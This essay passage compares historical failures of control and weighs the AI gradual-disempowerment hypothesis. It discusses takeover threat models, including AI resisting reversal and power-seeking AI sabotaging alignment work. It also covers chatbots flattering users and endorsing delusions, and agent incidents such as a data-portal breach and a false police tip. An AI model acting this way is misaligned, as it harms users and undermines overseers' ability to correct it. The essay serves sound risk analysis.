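| Case | Grade | Self-replicating | Noticed late | One party could stop it | Earlier state available | People depend on new state | Remedy impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
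| Mosquito in Brazil | Recovered | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coypu in England | Recovered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trappers | No |
| Rodents on South Georgia | Recovered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1987 crash | Recovered | No | No | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2010 Flash Crash | Recovered | No | Yes | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Textbook price | Recovered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
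| GPT-4o flattery | Recovered | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rabbits in Australia | Contained | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No | Yes |
| Knight Capital | Contained | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| RealPage and rents | Contained | No | Yes | Yes | No | Landlords | In part |
| Facebook's ranking | Contained | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Some publishers and parties | Yes |
| Cane toads in Australia | Unrecovered | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No | No |
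| Nile perch in Lake Victoria | Unrecovered | Yes | Yes | No | In part | Yes | No |
| Africanized bees | Unrecovered | Yes | Unclear | No | In part | Some beekeepers | No |
| Wolfsnail on Moorea | Unrecovered | Yes | Yes | No | In zoos | No | No |
| German petrol margins | Unrecovered | No | Yes | No | No | Some stations | None tried |

Whether one party could stop the process separates the outcomes much better than self-replication or late detection, which appear among both the successes and the failures. No single party could stop the process in any of the five unrecovered cases, and one party could at least partly stop it in all seven recovered cases. In three of the four contained cases, someone could stop the process, but either the earlier state was no longer available or the company was reluctant to restore it. The remedy was impaired in all four contained cases, but also in both market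 crashes, which recovered.

Some of this pattern is true by definition, because an episode can count as recovered only if people restored the earlier state, which must therefore have been available. Hindsight also affects the "one party" column. The charity on South Georgia looks able to remove the rats because it succeeded. After the first coypu campaign, many people might reasonably have put "No" for England.

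Several grades could change with a slightly different reading. Brazil's mosquito invasion counts as recovered because the insect is gone, although some 14,000 people died. By that standard, Knight would also count as recovered, since it lost only money. A strict grader might call the 1987 crash contained, because share prices took much longer to recover than orderly trading did.

Sixteen cases are also too few to separate the effects of six factors, particularly as they aren't independent. All the self-replicating cases are animals and all the others involve markets or software, so any other difference between those groups could be mistaken for an effect of self-replication.

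The choice of cases raises the prosecutor's fallacy again, since people remember these episodes because they went badly or because the rescue was impressive. A fair comparison would need to include Australia's earlier, harmless rabbit shipments and every pricing error that a shop assistant quickly corrected.

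## The argument that AI could disempower people gradually

In all sixteen cases in the comparison, the people trying to regain control could work through firms, government agencies and courts that depended on human staff. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis think AI could end that dependence. They argue that people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling, because at each step somebody would gain by letting AI do a little more.

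### From Christiano to Kasirzadeh

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower catastrophe than the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system suddenly taking over. He argued that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. As AI gets better at raising the numbers, they could drift further from what people wanted. Facebook's points for comments and angry reactions were a small example. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a more sudden danger, that training could favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence.

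In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, wrote about the ways many AI systems might interact. In one story, companies let AI take over their management because automated firms decide faster and earn more. These firms come to trade mostly with one another. None of them is trying to hurt anyone, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting down one firm would change little, because a competitor would soon take its place.

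In an interview with the podcast AXRP later in 2021, Christiano explained why people might be unable to undo such changes. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything that gets done, would not want people to reverse the changes, and would be powerful enough to stop them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, where one event causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited harm but together weaken society until it collapses. Years of fertiliser made the lake vulnerable to a storm in a similar way.

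### Six claims

Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the hypothesis in 2025. In their version nothing has to collapse, and the economy might even keep growing while people lose their say in it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, divides their argument into six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today.
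2. Voting and consumer spending help to keep them that way, and so does their need for human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly by pursuing its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would, which could pull these systems further from human interests.
5. If one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, as when powerful companies influence a government.
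6. People could therefore lose influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

80,000 Hours defends the first claim as a statement about the overall result, since people have become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous despite wars and pollution. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which has also drawn most of the criticism.

Supporters disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes it as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers get AI to do what they want. It also says humans would be unlikely to survive long afterward.

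### Why it matters that institutions need workers

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence large systems. People have explicit control when they can, for example, vote for a government or refuse to buy a product. They also have implicit influence because the systems cannot run without them. A government needs soldiers who will obey orders and taxpayers with income to tax, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if it never holds an election.

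Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending. A strike that halts all work and spending for a month costs it nearly 7 per cent of a year's revenue. If the share is only 10 per cent, the same strike costs it less than 1 per cent.

Something like this already exists in rentier states, which get most of their revenue from selling oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments become less accountable when they need their people less. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on resources had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway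 was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one.

The evidence therefore suggests that existing institutions matter a great deal, perhaps more than the source of revenue. The evidence could also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human police, doctors and civil servants, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not. On the other hand, several rich oil states look after their citizens quite generously while giving them little say in government, so people could lose influence without becoming poor.

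One objection is that modern societies already support millions of people who don't work, such as pensioners and children. But most pensioners can vote, and both groups have relatives whose work the economy needs. Nobody knows how well those protections would hold if the economy needed almost nobody's work.

### Would people lose their wealth?

One of the most detailed criticisms is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the hypothesis either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or end with a few people holding all the power. Davidson thinks a scenario where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is coherent, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

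Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems are paid, competition could push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because it is easy to make more copies. Governments could also tax away more than half of any AI income and give it to people. Many people own very little, so this could still mean extreme inequality, but humanity as a whole would stay rich.

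Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state much more once they lost their wages. Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends on the state. Another defender of the hypothesis answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. That is a good answer, and some arithmetic shows how much could depend on the tax.

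Suppose organisations that no person effectively controls own 1 per cent of all wealth, and people own the rest. The organisations reinvest nearly everything, so their wealth grows by 30 per cent a year, while people's grows by 10 per cent. If $x$ is the organisations' wealth divided by people's, then $x$ is multiplied by 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18, each year. Now suppose the state takes half of the organisations' income and gives it to people, who save it. Then

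$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1.15\,x_t}{1.10 + 0.15\,x_t}$$

| Years | Organisations' share of wealth without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 22% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 60% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 89% | 4.9% |

With the tax, the organisations' share eventually settles at 25 per cent, so Davidson's remedy works well in this example as long as the state keeps collecting it. If the state stops after 20 years, the organisations will own more than people do about 22 years later. The example also assumes that such organisations exist. Davidson doubts this, seeing no reason why competition would push anyone to let AI own property when people could tell their AI to make as much money as possible for them.

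Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one system stops supporting people, another has to compensate. If people can no longer earn an income through work, the state has to provide one. If the state no longer needs their taxes, public opinion has to hold it accountable. But if AI produces most of what people read and watch, public opinion may not be able to do that. Kulveit has compared the usual reassurances to a shell game, in which each expert assumes that the problem will be solved in a part of society they don't study.

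### Would people still shape their own culture?

Davidson replies that AI may produce most culture, but people with money will decide what sells. In this view, some people will get hooked on content that is bad for them, as already happens. They will visibly do worse than people who choose better, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Kulveit's example is anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who write about right-wing American politics on X. They influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than many of them. Davidson answered that the ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Another commenter thought that even if pro-human groups funded only 1 per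 cent of the AI-made content, that 1 per cent could be about as engaging as the rest.

Experiments on recommender systems provide some evidence for both sides. X's algorithm changed whom people followed and some of their political opinions, but not their party loyalty. A system people did not design for themselves influenced them, but that influence fell far short of deciding what they want out of life.

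### Would the people in charge lose power too?

A small number of people run states and leading AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how those people could all lose power if truthful AI advisers told them what was about to happen. These leaders would meet the same rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate.

Kulveit doubts that the people at the top control these institutions as much as Davidson supposes, and expects an institution's AI to serve the institution. A government's AI could be loyal to the state in general, and officials would then gradually end up approving decisions they had no real part in. Or it could be loyal to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes,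 such as protecting its people.

A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. Someone could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI do as it pleases with their domain. If enough rivals took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. The co-author also expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment even after somebody has found one. This second argument seems stronger, but making it means largely conceding Davidson's point, because the AI that people actually used would then be misaligned.

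Kulveit also pointed to Britain, where much happens in the king's name. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today he has almost no say in either.

A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was overthrown, and the American colonies broke away in a war over taxes. When Parliament later asked for what remained of royal power, kings had good reason to agree. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the traditional story than to gradual disempowerment.

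The same commenter allowed that ideas had helped, since most of the best writers were not high aristocrats and some kings and nobles were sincerely persuaded by what they read. Another commenter said that medieval kings had been useful mainly because they settled disputes between lords, and that they lost their justification when they tried to rule absolutely. The history supports Kulveit's point that a formal title can outlast the power behind it. It is poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing, since the kings who lost most of theirs knew what was happening.

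### How much depends on misaligned AI?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts in a way that is not terrible, and agrees that the hypothesis would fail if the word meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful thought. Davidson replied that if the hypothesis has to hold for AI aligned in Kulveit's weaker sense, gradual disempowerment is much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

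In the original post, Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and AI that does not seek power. To compete, people have to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and spend over 99 per cent of the resources on something worthless. They adopt beliefs that make this acceptable, for example that AI deserves to inherit the world, and prefer AI that does not contradict those beliefs. Countries fail to agree on limits because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its code.

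Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still thought it unlikely because millions of AI researchers could work on the remaining faults while the process unfolded. AI might therefore not stay partly misaligned for long. It would probably either improve or turn out to be so misaligned that it sabotaged the work, which is the older worry about AI that seeks power.

Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state, if they start good and reinforce one another, wouldn't help one another stay good. The lake model suggests both sides could be right, since a clear lake stays clear until something pushes it past the dividing point. For Kulveit and colleagues, the push is the falling need for human labour. Their account of its direction is plausible, but nobody has measured how large it is, or shown that society has a dividing point, let alone where it lies.

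### Resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only reinforcing feedback. In their scenarios, each harm makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone resists. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to produce opposing camps of people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

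The criticism is fair about organised conflict, which both scenarios mention only in passing, but less fair about balancing feedback in general. Votes, purchases and strikes are balancing loops, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that these will weaken. Jedlička's examples show that resistance can fail, since the machine-breakers did not keep the machines out for long. Strikes work because an employer needs the strikers, and AI might change that. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to prevent a revolution.

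The timing of resistance therefore seems decisive. Resistance is likely to be strongest while many people are losing work but others are still hard to replace. It could change the outcome then, but might not a generation later.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its simulation, institutions that spend their effort on visible crises lose the experts they need to challenge AI decisions. Common safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These timescales reflect the assumptions Sahoo put into the equations, so they are weak evidence of how long a real government would have.

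### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

All of this concerns the future, but researchers have begun to look for a related problem in how people use AI now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

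A transcript seldom reveals a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot had written.

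| What the ratings covered | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user's actions had been distorted | 0.018% |

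Sharma and colleagues estimate that even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

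In the most worrying conversations about reality, users usually described a suspicion, for example that relatives or the police were conspiring against them, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the users built on its answer. The chatbot rarely invented things itself. Most users who acted on such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. In other conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner and used them unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

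Two other findings matter more for the hypothesis than the rates. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. This rise is hard to interpret because the kind of people who send feedback may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular model. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train on that approval, they could reinforce the behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery.

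The exact rates should also be treated with some caution. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure would count "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The study could also miss cases, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who come to regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

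Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They link the two subjects by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If such teams do better work but express human values less faithfully, the economy could start to drift from those values while people still hold the jobs. This is a reasonable guess about how one problem might lead to the other, but the study did not test it. It followed conversations, not firms or governments, and a chatbot influencing how someone resolves an inner conflict is very different from people losing the vote.

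### Two detection delays in 2026

Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, give a rough idea of how long it takes people outside a company to learn of a fault. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

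Both delays include the time taken to notice the event and the time taken to tell the authorities, so they don't show how quickly the companies' own monitoring worked. They are also only two cases, and nobody can count undiscovered incidents. Still, each was a single event that happened on a particular day and left a record, whereas a slow transfer of decisions from people to AI has no single date and gives no police force a reason to complain.

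### The six factors applied to AI

Each of the six factors in the comparison of past cases raises a question about gradual disempowerment.

AI software can copy itself or be copied far faster than a toad can breed, but every copy needs chips and electricity that somebody has to supply. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it is the pressure to adopt AI that spreads by itself, because each firm that automates makes it harder for its rivals not to. This is closer to Arthur's increasing returns than to an invasion. Switching off a program could therefore work, but its owner may be unable to do so without losing too much business to rivals.

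People seem likely to notice the loss of control late. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI would succeed, as 80,000 Hours points out, and only later find that they could not safely ignore its advice. There is also no agreed measure of how much control people have now, and even today a majority of voters can't reliably get a particular data centre shut down. Davidson sees the slow pace as an advantage, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then. But petrol drivers and the people around Lake Victoria also had plenty of time, and time helps only if someone is measuring the right thing and can still act on it.

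A single party could stop some parts of the process but not others. A company can withdraw its own AI system, and agreement among the few leading companies would be easier than among thousands of farmers with ponds. But a company cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, and no single government can decide how much the rest of the world automates. Facebook's history also suggests that the power to stop something does little for the public if the owner profits from continuing.

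Society could only partly return to its earlier state. Old software is easy to keep, as OpenAI did, but if hospitals stopped training doctors for thirty years, restoring the old computer system would not bring back people who knew how to work without AI. Sharma and colleagues reasonably point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people, since those who use satellite navigation don't need to steer by the stars. The skills that matter here are the ones people would need to check AI's decisions or replace it.

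The hypothesis centres on dependence, which is where the past cases fit it best. Fishermen and factories came to need the Nile perch within a few decades, and some users of GPT-4o objected to losing it after little more than a year. But people can depend on something without losing control of it, as a city depends on its water company and can still replace the managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking them back.

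Finally, AI could weaken efforts to limit it. Governments that wanted to limit AI might rely on AI systems to draft the rules, estimate their cost and inform voters about them. If those systems shared a bias, it would affect every step. The nearest precedent is Facebook, which judged proposed corrections partly by their effect on engagement.

Based on these answers, gradual disempowerment would look most like the Nile perch case, where nobody could stop the process and many people came to need it. But the answers come largely from a story written to show how control could be lost, so a bad score is expected. Davidson's version, with a few well-informed leaders and truthful AI, would score much better. The factors are more useful for checking real institutions than for estimating how likely the story is.

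### Where the historical analogy fails

In every past case, people did the correcting, even when they used machines to help. They trapped the coypu, cancelled the share trades and rewrote the ranking formula. With AI, people may rely on the system that needs correcting to understand the problem and fix it. This makes recovery harder if the AI is biased or works against them, but easier, in a way that has no precedent, if it is honest and competent enough to help them predict its behaviour and design safeguards.

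Past failures also left most of the world unaffected. Soper had money from an American charity and a method that worked in other places, and the team that killed South Georgia's rats brought helicopters and bait from outside. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the economy, culture and the state changing together in much of the world, so there might be no unaffected place to get help from. Jedlička's expectation that countries will diverge is reassuring. If some automate more slowly, they will preserve skills and institutions that others could copy, provided competition doesn't force them to catch up.

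People who suffered from the earlier failures kept their bargaining power. A Queensland farmer whose dogs died from eating toads could still vote, sell cattle and write to the newspaper, and the government needed farmers. The hypothesis predicts that people would lose some of this leverage as the problem grew, so a later response would be weaker. None of the sixteen cases tests this prediction, and the rentier states only partly make up for that.

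Another difference, which favours people, is that researchers have been publishing scenarios of AI disempowerment since at least 2019, whereas almost nobody was watching for trouble when Austin released his rabbits. These warnings could prevent the outcome they predict, an effect Merton described. Jedlička likewise argues that expecting a dramatic change from AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or prevent it. But a warning can also go unheeded, as Froggatt's did when his correct, public prediction about the cane toad was overruled.

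Societies have so far usually corrected their technological mistakes before losing the ability to do so, but Jedlička warns that survivorship bias makes this record less reassuring. If people had ever permanently lost control of their whole civilisation, they would probably not be able to record it. The absence of such a case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though it is not evidence of danger.
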